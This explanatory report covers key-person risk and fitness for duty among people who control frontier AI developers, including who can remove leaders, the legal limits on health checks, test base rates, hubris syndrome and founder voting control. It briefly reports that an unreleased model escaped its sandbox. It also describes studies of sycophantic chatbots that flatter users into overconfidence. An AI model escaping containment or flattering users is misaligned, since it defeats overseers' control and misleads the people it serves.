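# Key-person risk and fitness for duty among people controlling frontier AI

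## Who holds decisive control, and what unfitness means

Key-person risk is the danger that an organisation, or the people who depend on it, will be seriously harmed because one individual dies, leaves, falls ill or begins to judge badly. Some professions manage part of this risk by checking fitness for duty, meaning whether a person's physical health, mental state and conduct allow them to do their job safely at a given time. Airlines expect it of pilots, and armed forces expect it of the people who handle nuclear weapons. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence also depend on a few individuals, whose decisions affect people far outside the company. These companies differ widely in how anyone would notice that one of those individuals had become unfit, and in who could then act.

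### Decisions that can rest with one person

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of what anyone has built. Because capability is hard to measure, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) uses computation to define frontier models, as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Few companies can afford that much computation, which is one reason so few people control such models.

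These people can start or halt training. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed computing environment meant to contain it (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argued that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards. Such a rule would at least make the developer write down its reasons for continuing.

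Release is the more visible decision. In September 2026, OpenAI withheld a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

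Announcements of this kind seldom reveal who inside the company decided, but OpenAI has put its decision process in writing. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. That person also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms, and may decide without the group, since it has no power to "filibuster". The board can review and reverse the decision. These rules date from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began rewriting them in August 2026, after a model neared the critical threshold for cyberattack ability.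 In November, *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) still described the chief executive as making the ultimate decision.

Anthropic's arrangement is less clear. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI and law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. An earlier version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's framework, gave the chief executive and one other officer the final say on whether a model stayed below a danger threshold.

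Other powers attract less attention than the power to decide on a launch. Developers can give selected customers access to abilities that they deny to everyone else, and OpenAI lists this among its possible safeguards. It works only if the customers are chosen well, and outsiders rarely see the choice. Leaders can also overrule or reorganise the staff whose job is to object. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Dealings with governments can also depend on one person. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, it listed both the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation among the risks to investors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

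Decisive control is the power to settle how a frontier model is trained, released or used, even when others object. Many executives make the first decision on a launch, but a chief executive whose board can overrule and dismiss them does not have decisive control, whatever their job description.

### Who can remove the leader

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors, and the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive. So to know who could remove the head of an AI developer, one has to know who chooses its directors.

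A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, holds decisive control of OpenAI. Stokel-Walker writes that it owns 26% of the business, but that a memorandum with California's attorney general confirms its authority to appoint and remove every director. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, so those with the power to intervene are largely the same people who are already in charge of oversight.

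Anthropic splits the power to choose its directors between a trust and its shareholders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees the company intends to be independent and financially disinterested, elects and removes a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders casts 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. The trust's majority is less secure than it appears. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that in early October, before the company went public, one of the four board seats filled by the trust was vacant. That left three directors chosen by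 the trust and three others, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie.

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, is the simplest case. Its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) estimated that Elon Musk would hold about 83.6% of the votes after the listing. According to an excerpt of the filing that Wang and Binnie quoted for Reuters in April 2026, only the holders of Class B shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman. He owns more than 90% of those shares.

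| Developer | Who leads | Who can remove the leader | Has anyone used that power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive | The board, whose directors the OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove | Yes: the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive | The board; the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most directors, and the co-founders' company controls the vote for the rest | No known case |
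| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk, chief executive and chairman | Holders of Class B shares, about 91.6% of which belong to Musk (SpaceX) | No known case; Musk would have to vote against himself |
| Google* | Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent, Alphabet; Demis Hassabis runs the AI laboratory, Google DeepMind | Alphabet's board; the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes that elect it | No known case |
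| Meta* | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive and chairman | The board; Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes that elect it | No known case |
| DeepSeek* | Liang Wenfeng, founder and chief executive | No independent body that is publicly known; Liang holds a controlling stake in the private company | No known case |

*Position at the end of 2025; the other entries describe late 2026.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence, because every leader in the table may have been fit throughout, or nobody with doubts may have had the votes. For comparison, *The resignation of Jensen Huang marks the end of an era* (Whitehead and Nash, 2026) reports that the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who held under 4% of the votes, resigned in November 2026 after a board investigation.

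### Absence and presence

What companies call key-person planning is mostly about what happens if a leader dies, falls ill or quits and nobody is ready to take over. Natti (2026), in *CEO succession*, collects examples from India. Shares in Equitas Small Finance Bank fell 27% in two trading days after its founder and chief executive resigned over a perceived conflict of interest. When Tata Sons ousted its chairman, Cyrus Mistry, in 2016 without a successor ready, his predecessor, Ratan Tata, returned for about five months. Share prices measure investors' alarm, not harm to the public. At an AI developer, the worse outcome would be a dangerous training run that nobody present had the authority to stop.

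The problem of presence is the reverse, where a leader who should no longer be in charge is still there and signing things. Musk has enough control of SpaceX that its board could not fire him if this happened. *Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026) recounts that on a Tesla earnings call in July 2025, he said he wanted more ownership of the carmaker, but not so much control that its board could not fire him if he went "crazy".

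A company can make one of these problems worse by addressing the other. A board that fears losing its founder may offer him more shares and votes to stay, but every additional vote makes him harder to remove. Deputies raise a similar difficulty. OpenAI's framework lets the chief executive designate someone else to make release decisions, which is sensible cover for a holiday or a hospital stay, but a chief executive who became unfit would still be choosing the deputy.

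Anthropic's plans for when its founders have left show the same trade-off. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that once most of the co-founders and their special share are gone, the board will split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Companies have used staggered boards to resist hostile takeovers, because a buyer who wins one annual election gets only a third of the seats and needs a second election for a majority. Shareholders trying to replace a board that was protecting an unfit chief executive would face the same wait. The trust's separate right to remove its own directors reduces this problem if the trust is willing to use it.

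Making leaders easier to remove reduces the risk that an unfit one stays in control, but it makes a sudden absence more likely. It also makes it easier for people with bad motives to force out a sound leader. A ready successor whom the leader did not choose helps both when a leader is suddenly absent and when an unfit one needs to be removed, since a board will find it easier to dismiss someone it can replace immediately. The Tata case suggests how awkward the situation can become without such a successor.

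### Impairment, erratic judgement and capture

A leader can become unfit in different ways, and evidence for one may be worthless for another.

*Impairment* is reduced capacity to do the job because of illness, drugs, exhaustion, cognitive decline or mental disorder. Suppose a chief executive has slept three hours a night for a month and approves a release after misreading a test report she would normally understand easily. She means well and hasn't been bribed, but she needs sleep, and someone else needs to review the report.

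*Erratic judgement* means decisions that are impulsive, inconsistent or detached from evidence, whether or not they have a medical cause. For example, an executive might cancel a launch on Monday, reinstate it on Tuesday after a rival mocks him online, and cancel it again on Thursday, with no new test results all week. His colleagues could not rely on his decisions, even if a doctor found nothing wrong with him.

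*Capture* means that pressure, dependence or reward leads a person to make decisions that serve an outside interest, such as a foreign or domestic government, an investor or a private holding. For example, a founder might have a large personal loan from a fund owned by a foreign government. When the fund asks for early access to an unreleased model, he grants it and tells the board it is a commercial trial. He may be healthy, calm and consistent, so a medical examination would miss the problem, but a review of his finances might reveal it.

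One of these conditions can lead to another. A hidden addiction impairs a person some of the time, and it exposes them to blackmail even when they are not impaired. There is also no sharp line between capture and ordinary self-interest, because nearly every founder owns shares in the company and wants them to rise. Colleagues can manage the conflict of interest if they know about the shareholding and can allow for it. The conflict becomes capture when the outside interest determines the person's decisions.

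A person is not unfit merely because critics dislike a decision. An investor could find Amodei's pause on releases timid and a safety campaigner could find it overdue, but neither reaction is evidence about his fitness. Outcomes don't settle the question either, because a fit executive can make a calamitous choice and an impaired one can get lucky. Better evidence is how the person decided, including whether the reasons matched what was known at the time and whether the same facts would have produced the same answer a week later. Critics can also ask themselves whether they would have raised the question of fitness if the decision had gone their way. Without checks like these, people will call executives "unfit" to win arguments about strategy, and boards will learn to ignore the word.

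### Notice, judge, act, make it last

Any check on a leader requires four steps. Somebody must notice the problem, and somebody must judge whether it is real and serious enough to matter. Somebody with the authority must then act by reversing a decision or by suspending or dismissing the person. Finally, the action must last, and OpenAI's board failed at this step in 2023.

The check succeeds only if all four steps work, so it is weaker than it looks. If each step worked four times in five, independently of the others, the whole check would succeed about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Assuming independence is probably generous, because a leader who appoints the people who watch him and controls the votes that elect the people who judge him weakens several steps at once.

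Strengthening one step does not strengthen the next. In April 2026 Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy so that the Long-Term Benefit Trust must receive regular briefings, may request outside review of the company's risk reports, and approves the reviewers. That gives the trustees a better chance of noticing problems with a model and perhaps, indirectly, with the judgement of whoever approved it. The change does not add to their power to act, which comes from their right to elect directors. At SpaceX, even if everyone noticed a problem and agreed about it, acting on it would still require Musk's vote.

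A board also needs to reach sound conclusions quickly. Three months may be fast enough for an accounting question, but it is too slow for a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), because nobody can recall them once others have downloaded them.

### What a board may ask about an executive's health

When the suspected problem is medical, the law directly constrains the first two steps. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act (1990), an employer may not ask employees about a disability or require a medical examination unless the inquiry is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these rules, interprets this as requiring objective evidence, so rumour or the employee's age alone is not enough. The employer must reasonably believe from that evidence that a medical condition will impair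 the employee's ability to do essential parts of the job, or will make the employee a direct threat, meaning a significant risk of substantial harm that no reasonable adjustment would remove.

An employer may test for illegal drugs because the Act does not treat such a test as a medical examination, but it does treat an alcohol test as one. Employers mostly may not ask about prescription medicines, though the commission makes an exception for jobs that affect public safety, such as those of airline pilots and armed police officers. It is an open question whether a chief executive who approves the release of frontier models holds such a job. An employer must keep even lawfully obtained medical information in a separate confidential file and may share it with very few people, so a board that learned of a serious diagnosis could not freely circulate it among staff or investors.

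Other countries also set limits. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation places health data in a special category that employers may process only on narrow grounds, and China's Personal Information Protection Law treats medical information as sensitive. In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, the Equality Act 2010 bars most questions about health before a job offer.

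A board may question an executive's conduct, such as why he missed four meetings, reversed a decision twice or ignored a test report. It may also hold him to the same standards as anyone else without mentioning a diagnosis. Boards therefore have a practical reason to look at how a leader is working before looking into the cause.

The American statute also may not protect every founder. It covers employees, and in *Clackamas Gastroenterology Associates v. Wells* (2003) the Supreme Court endorsed a test for deciding when someone who owns and directs a business counts as an employee. One factor is whether the organisation can hire or fire the person. A founder whom nobody can dismiss might therefore fall outside the Act, though a board that cannot dismiss him has little means of making him answer its questions anyway.

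## How well impairment and bad judgement can be detected

A board with full legal authority to examine its chief executive would still have to choose a method. The available methods measure different things, and they are far better at detecting alcohol in the blood than bad judgement.

### What each instrument measures

In a medical examination, a doctor looks for disease by taking a history, checking the heart, blood and nervous system, and ordering scans if something seems wrong. The results may explain why an executive has become forgetful or exhausted, but they may also reveal conditions that don't affect the job. Because the examination covers only one day, it may miss an illness that comes and goes.

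A breath test estimates how much alcohol is in the blood at the time of the test. A urine test mostly detects what remains after the body breaks down a drug, and these traces can last for days after the effects have worn off. A positive urine test therefore shows that someone took the drug, but not that they were impaired at work. A negative result applies only to the drugs the laboratory tested for.

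Cognitive screening tests take about ten minutes. One common test, the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, is scored out of 30 and includes tasks such as drawing a clock face and recalling five words after a delay. Its designers wanted to detect mild impairment in patients who might be developing dementia. An executive who started out very able could decline noticeably and still score in the normal range. Comparing the result with the same person's score from five years earlier, if one exists, would reveal more.

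In a structured psychiatric interview, a clinician asks set questions based on the published criteria for each disorder. The fixed wording makes two clinicians more likely to reach the same diagnosis. But the method depends on candid answers, and a founder who could lose his company has good reason not to give them. A diagnosis also doesn't settle whether someone is fit for duty, since many people with depression or bipolar disorder do demanding jobs well.

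Colleagues see behaviour that clinicians do not, such as missed meetings, unread reports and decisions reversed without explanation. Observations of this kind over several months are probably the best available evidence of erratic judgement. But colleagues' reports may be unreliable, because most of them owe their jobs to the leader and a few may want to replace him. Nuclear forces require personnel to report such concerns as part of continuous evaluation. Outsiders can judge only from speeches, interviews and posts, but they do not need the leader's cooperation to do so.

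To measure how accurate any of these methods is, researchers need an independent way to establish who has the condition. For alcohol, they can analyse a blood sample. There is no equivalent for "unfit to decide whether to release a frontier model", so nobody knows how accurately these methods would detect it. We can still assume generous accuracy figures and see what would follow.

### Why most alarms would be false

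Two numbers describe a test's accuracy. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of unfit people whom the test flags, and specificity, *c*, is the share of fit people whom it clears. The base rate, *p*, is the share of the group who are unfit to begin with. Of everyone who takes the test, a fraction *ps* are unfit and flagged, while a fraction (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) are fit and flagged anyway. The chance that a flagged person is truly unfit is the first fraction divided by the sum of both:

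*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

Suppose 2% of executives are unfit, and a test for unfitness has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. Among 1,000 executives, the test flags 16 of the 20 who are unfit and 98 of the 980 who are fit. Of the 114 executives flagged, 16 are unfit, or about 14%.

A more sensitive test would hardly help. Even if it caught all 20 unfit executives, only 17% of the alarms would be correct, because nearly all the errors come from the large group of fit people. Raising the specificity to 0.99 would increase the share of correct alarms to 62%.

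The other way to improve the result is to test fewer people. If a board examines only executives whose colleagues have already reported worrying changes, the base rate might be 20%, and the same test would then be correct for 67% of the people it flagged. American law requires objective evidence before an employer can order a medical examination, which pushes boards towards the situations in which an examination is most informative. Under routine testing, a fit executive who took this test every year for ten years would have a 65% chance of failing at least once, assuming that each year's errors were independent.

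A 14% chance of unfitness doesn't justify dismissing anyone. But it is seven times the chance before the test, and if the person is about to publish a model's weights, which nobody can recall, it may well justify having someone else review the decision. The board needs stronger evidence for responses that are harder to undo.

### Ten spies among ten thousand

The most thorough public work on this problem concerns the polygraph, or lie detector, which is more relevant to capture than to impairment. An examiner asks questions while the machine records heart rate and other bodily responses, then infers from the recordings whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) assessed the polygraph's use on staff at the US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories.

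The committee imagined testing 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed the test was more accurate than it expected real polygraphs to be, with an accuracy index of 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It then calculated the results for two pass-fail thresholds.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
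| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

With the first setting, about one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. With the second, about one in 20 is, but eight of the ten spies keep their jobs. The second setting classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everybody without a test would be right 99.9% of the time.

Real polygraphs probably do worse. The National Research Council found a median accuracy index of 0.86 across laboratory datasets, but examiners in those experiments mostly asked about one incident, such as a mock theft. Screening questions are vaguer ("Did you ever reveal classified information?"), and an honest person may be unsure how to answer them. Anxiety can produce the same bodily responses as lying, and a trained spy may be able to control them. A board worried about capture would do better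 to ask whether a particular fund requested early access to a particular model, and then check the records.

The committee concluded that federal agencies could not justify relying on the polygraph to screen employees, and that if they used it at all, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation. Doctors also use imperfect screening tests, but they can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test, which polygraph examiners cannot do. The committee thought polygraphs might deter some spies and prompt some confessions, whatever their accuracy, but warned that too much faith in them could lead agencies to relax other precautions. The Department of Energy later narrowed its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

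### How much a leader's condition matters

Detecting impairment is worthwhile only if a leader's condition affects how well the company runs. The best evidence that it does comes from Denmark, where researchers can link company accounts to hospital records. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) followed 12,753 firms from 1996 to 2012 and compared each firm's results under the same chief executive as the time that person spent in hospital varied. A ten-day stay reduced operating profitability by half a percentage point, or 5.8% of its average level. Investment and asset growth also fell, and financial distress became more likely. The effect was about half as large when other senior managers went into hospital.

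The researchers repeated the analysis using only illnesses that medical research does not link to stress, in case struggling companies had made their chief executives ill. They also repeated it using only the deadliest diseases, which few people would delay treating, in case executives had waited until business was slow to seek care. The results were similar both times.

The study is better evidence about absence than about impaired leaders who keep working, because even a short hospital stay keeps people away for a long time. Danish employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed an average of 39 working days that year, compared with seven for those with no stay. An earlier working paper by the same three economists (2010) comes a little closer to impairment, finding that deaths in a chief executive's immediate family were also strongly correlated with declines at the firm. However,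 a grieving executive may be absent as well as distracted.

These were mostly small and medium-sized companies, according to INSEAD (2020), the business school where one of the economists teaches, so it is risky to apply the 5.8% to a company like OpenAI. But Bennedsen and colleagues found larger effects in fast-growing firms, in industries with highly educated staff, and where power was concentrated, including firms with no board. The first two conditions fit AI developers well, and the third fits some of them. However, Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, found that shareholders tend to gain when old chief executives die.

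Exhaustion is harder to trace in company accounts. In laboratories, sleep loss most reliably causes lapses of attention and slower reactions, while its effects on complex decisions vary more from task to task. People who sleep too little for many nights also tend to underestimate their impairment, so asking a tired executive whether she feels fine is a poor check. These experiments usually involve ordinary volunteers doing short tasks, so they can't be used to estimate how much worse a chief executive's decision about a model release would be. A board can at least check calendars to see who has been working through the night.

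### Whether power itself distorts judgement

David Owen, a neurologist and former British foreign secretary, argued that holding power can itself damage a person's judgement. He and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson named the condition "hubris syndrome" in 2009 and listed 14 signs of it. Nine overlap with recognised personality disorders. The other five, which they considered unique to the syndrome, include identifying oneself completely with the nation or organisation, and being so sure of a broad moral vision that one stops considering cost and practicality. A diagnosis would require at least three of the 14 signs, including one of those five, and the leader would have to develop them after gaining power.

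Selten (2023), in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, wants psychiatrists to take the syndrome seriously but acknowledges the idea's weakness. Neither of the main diagnostic manuals includes it. Researchers normally establish a diagnosis by having several clinicians observe the same interview and checking whether they agree, but leaders with hubris are very unlikely to sit for one. Selten proposes getting consent from successful young politicians and businesspeople before they reach the top, then following them. That would be the right study because it could separate people whom power changed from those who already had these traits and rose partly because of them.

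Lawrence Freedman, who studies decisions about war and peace, doubts that observers can recognise the signs of bad judgement without knowing how things turned out. In *Mental states and political decisions* (2011), he argues that if Margaret Thatcher's enormous gamble in the Falklands in 1982 had failed, people would still be debating her recklessness. He also warns against blaming illness too quickly. John F. Kennedy had back pain for much of his presidency and at times took a dangerous mixture of medicines, yet he handled the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 far better than the Bay of Pigs invasion a year earlier. Freedman thinks the simplest explanation is that Kennedy had learned to question the advice he received. The Shah of Iran is a less clear case. He was dying of cancer in 1978 and wavered between reform and repression, but he was also facing the results of bad decisions he had made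 while well.

Freedman's objection is strong against any checklist that contains words like "reckless", but weaker against a check on how someone makes decisions. A board doesn't need to know whether a release went badly to see that the chief executive refused to read a safety report.

Other researchers have looked for hubris in leaders' speech, which can be studied without the leader's cooperation. Earlier work on British prime ministers had linked hubris to saying "we" more often relative to "I". Magyari, Pléh and Forgács (2022), in *The Hungarian hubris syndrome*, counted these words in 454 mostly unscripted contributions to parliament by four Hungarian prime ministers. The two who served more than one term both said "we" more in their second. Its share of first-person pronouns rose from 42% to 57% for one and from 23% to 54% for the other, though the 23% is based on only 26 words.

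This shows that the two men's speech changed, but the study had no independent measure of whether their judgement did. A prime minister with a bigger majority may say "we" more often because there are more people to speak for. Selten mentions newer work in which machine-learning algorithms separated hubristic from non-hubristic speech, but someone first has to decide which speakers are hubristic. Chief executives are harder to assess this way because they normally say "we" when speaking for their companies.

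Owen and Davidson put most of their hope, according to the British Psychological Society, in term limits and in political climates that hold leaders accountable, neither of which requires anyone to make a diagnosis.

### Flattery from chatbots

Supreme power isolates leaders and encourages their advisers to flatter them, as Freedman observes in discussing the Shah. Chatbots can now give anyone some of the same flattery. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with, flatters or validates its users too readily, and several recent experiments have tested how this affects people.

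*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about admitting fault. The researchers first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel in which online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read either a flattering or a critical reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

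Flattery made participants more certain they were right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined quarrels and 25% in the real ones. It also made them less willing to apologise or put things right, by 28% and 21% in the imagined quarrels and 10% in the real ones. The smaller effects from the real quarrels are probably the better guide. Telling people the reply came from an AI made no significant difference, so a label would offer little protection.

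*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political attitudes with 3,285 participants. Short conversations with flattering chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, and raised their opinion of their own intelligence and empathy relative to other people's. Participants also thought the flattering chatbots were unbiased. But the researchers had instructed these chatbots to validate people, and standard models without that instruction had no effect on political attitudes.

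In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a range of choices, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and recorded which way each person was leaning before some of them consulted a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together if they consulted the chatbot than if they didn't, by 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely choices vary). Of 249 researchers the economists surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite.

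A deliberately more flattering version weakened this effect but did not push people further apart than having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users learn useful facts from the model and discount its flattery. People who used AI at least weekly moved more than others. Users also became more confident in their decisions. Their accuracy improved too on questions with a correct answer, so some of that confidence was deserved.

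These findings are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Cheng and colleagues compared flattering AI with critical AI and asked people about their own behaviour, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared AI with no AI and mostly set problems that didn't involve anyone's pride. A chief executive deciding whether to admit that a release was a mistake is closer to the situation Cheng and colleagues studied. However, none of the three studies was about executives. Cheng and colleagues recruited Americans with an average age of 38, and Hedrih (2026) reports in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* that the first sample in the political experiments came from an online recruitment service. Executives may discount flattery better than most people after years of practice, or they may have come to expect it.

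### Diagnosis from a distance

When a leader refuses an examination, commentators may try to judge the leader's fitness without one. In 1964, *Fact* magazine asked 12,356 American psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, was fit to be president, and based an article on the 2,417 replies. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, the medical director of the American Psychiatric Association warned the editor before publication that the answers were not valid without a thorough clinical examination. The survey was also a poor guide to what the profession thought, because about four in five of the psychiatrists did not reply.

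In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association adopted what is now called the Goldwater rule. Psychiatrists may explain psychiatric issues to the public in general terms, but may not offer a professional opinion on a public figure unless they have examined the person and have permission to speak. The association's *APA Remains Committed to Supporting Goldwater Rule* gives three reasons: such opinions violate consent, depart from established methods of examination, and may stigmatise people with mental illness. Psychiatric News' *As Another Election Looms, the Goldwater Rule Remains Relevant as Ever* reports that the American Psychological Association has taken a similar position on diagnosing living public figures in the media.

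Some psychiatrists think the rule keeps useful knowledge from the public. According to Psychiatric News (2017), Claire Pouncey called it closer to etiquette than to an enforceable moral principle and said that it becomes unethical when it works as a gag. Bioethics Today's *A Professional Association's Complicity with Tyranny* accuses the association of stretching the rule until it silenced even psychiatrists who were not diagnosing anyone. Owen (2016), in *Hubris Syndrome and Hubris trait*, argues that doctors should be free to offer informed comment on the character and conduct of leaders they do not treat. The rule also lets a leader block expert opinion by declining to be examined, which an impaired leader has more reason than most to do.

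The heads of AI companies have already attracted this kind of commentary. In November 2023, on the day Sam Altman's return to OpenAI was settled, IMD published *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn't be made by "dark personalities"* by Michael Watkins, a professor of leadership. Watkins repeated a quotation from *The New Yorker* in which Altman told the founders of one of his companies that he had guns, gold, gas masks and land he could fly to in a catastrophe, though he tried not to think about it too much. Watkins wrote that this, if true, raised questions for him about Altman's fitness to make decisions about AI. The article included no reply from Altman. Watkins is not a psychiatrist and offered no diagnosis, so the Goldwater rule did not apply to him, but his inference has the weakness the rule was meant to address. A magazine quotation cannot show whether someone stores gas masks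 out of anxiety, prudence or a liking for equipment.

Watkins added a sample fitness test, which he labelled as an illustration and "not an actual instrument". Its statements include "I am a risk-taker" and "I worry a lot about making mistakes". Many founders would agree with the first, and a good safety engineer might agree with the second. A test like this would have low specificity, meaning it would flag many fit people. Its sensitivity might also be low, because anyone who wanted to keep the job could see which answers to give.

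Commentators can describe conduct without claiming to know its cause. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* (2026) describes software that profiles political candidates this way. Its designers rejected labels such as "narcissist" because applying them properly requires the person to take validated tests. The software must instead describe patterns of behaviour, such as how a candidate responds to criticism, and give at least one verifiable example of each, along with any contrary evidence. A board could ask for the same from anyone who reports a concern about its chief executive.

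## Founder voting control

Notes on a chief executive's conduct are useful only if they reach someone who can outvote him. At some AI developers, nobody can outvote the chief executive, because he is a founder who holds most of the votes while owning a minority of the shares.

### How a minority of shares becomes a majority of votes

Companies with multi-class shares attach more votes to some shares than to others. Suppose the founders own a fraction *f* of the shares, each carrying *k* votes, and everyone else's shares carry one vote each. The founders then have *kf* votes for every 1 − *f* that the others have. They hold a majority when *kf* is larger than 1 − *f*, which is the same as

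*f* > 1 / (*k* + 1)

Founders' shares typically carry ten or even 20 votes each, according to Fortune (2026). Founders need about 9.1% of the shares for a majority of the votes at ten votes per share, and about 4.8% at 20. A founder with 20% of a company and ten votes per share casts about 71% of the votes.

Founders whose shares carry extra votes can keep control through a lot of dilution. When a company issues new shares to raise money or pay staff, existing shareholders own a smaller fraction of it. But a founder who starts with 30% of the shares, with ten votes each to everyone else's one, keeps a majority of the votes until the company has more than tripled its share count. Some companies, including Google's parent, Alphabet, also issue shares with no votes, which don't reduce the founders' share of the vote.

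Multi-class shares have become much more common. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

### SpaceX

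SpaceX's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put Elon Musk's share of all votes after the listing at about 82.4%, slightly below the estimate in the company's European prospectus. Only the Class B holders can remove Musk, and they elect a majority of the directors by themselves. Musk owns about 91.6% of the Class B shares.

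Most founders with a voting majority face a board that can dismiss them, even if the directors face consequences afterward. The SpaceX clause takes that power away from the board. Lucian Bebchuk, a law professor at Harvard, called the clause "not common" in the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, since boards usually keep the formal power to remove a chief executive.

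The separate Class B vote also makes Musk's position stronger than the 9.1% formula implies. Class B shares convert when their owner transfers them, so selling them shrinks the class as well as his holding. If the other Class B holders kept their shares, Musk could sell 90% of his and still own about 52% of the remaining class. His remaining Class B shares would then be roughly 4% of all the company's shares, based on its voting figures.

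Under Nasdaq's rules, SpaceX is a "controlled company" because one person holds more than half the votes for directors. That exempts it from having a majority of independent directors (investingLive, 2026) and from having independent committees for pay and nominations. Federal rules still require an independent audit committee, but auditors mostly ask about accounts. A board with fewer outsiders is less likely to notice a change in the chief executive or to hear about one from worried staff.

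Shareholders who lose a vote can sometimes bring a derivative suit, in which they sue directors on the company's behalf. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and since 2025 Texas has let listed companies set a minimum stake for bringing these suits of up to 3% of the shares, held alone or as a group. A 3% stake in SpaceX costs tens of billions of dollars.

Suppose Musk were unconscious for two months after an accident. Other officers could keep the company running, and the board could ask one of them to cover his duties. To replace him formally, however, someone would have to vote his Class B shares. That person might be an agent he had named in a durable power of attorney, which stays valid after its signer loses capacity, a trustee if he had put the shares in a trust, or a court-appointed guardian. The board and other investors would have had no say in choosing this person, who would control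 more than four-fifths of the votes at a major AI developer.

Now suppose he was awake and lucid but making wild decisions. A Texas court can appoint a guardian only on clear and convincing evidence that a person is incapacitated, meaning substantially unable to look after himself or manage his money. A court could easily find that someone who cancelled and reinstated the same model release three times in a week was not incapacitated. The directors could object, but Musk can remove the Class B directors and fill their seats. The first two of the four steps, noticing and judging, might succeed, but the third, acting, would need his consent.

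### A controller whose capacity is in doubt

People sometimes disagree about whether a controlling shareholder is competent. Sumner Redstone held nearly 80% of the votes at the media companies Viacom and CBS through his family's company, National Amusements, but only about a tenth of their equity. In 2015 a former companion, Manuela Herzer, asked a California court to find that he lacked the mental capacity to make decisions about his own care. His lawyers disputed this, and in May 2016 the judge dismissed her case.

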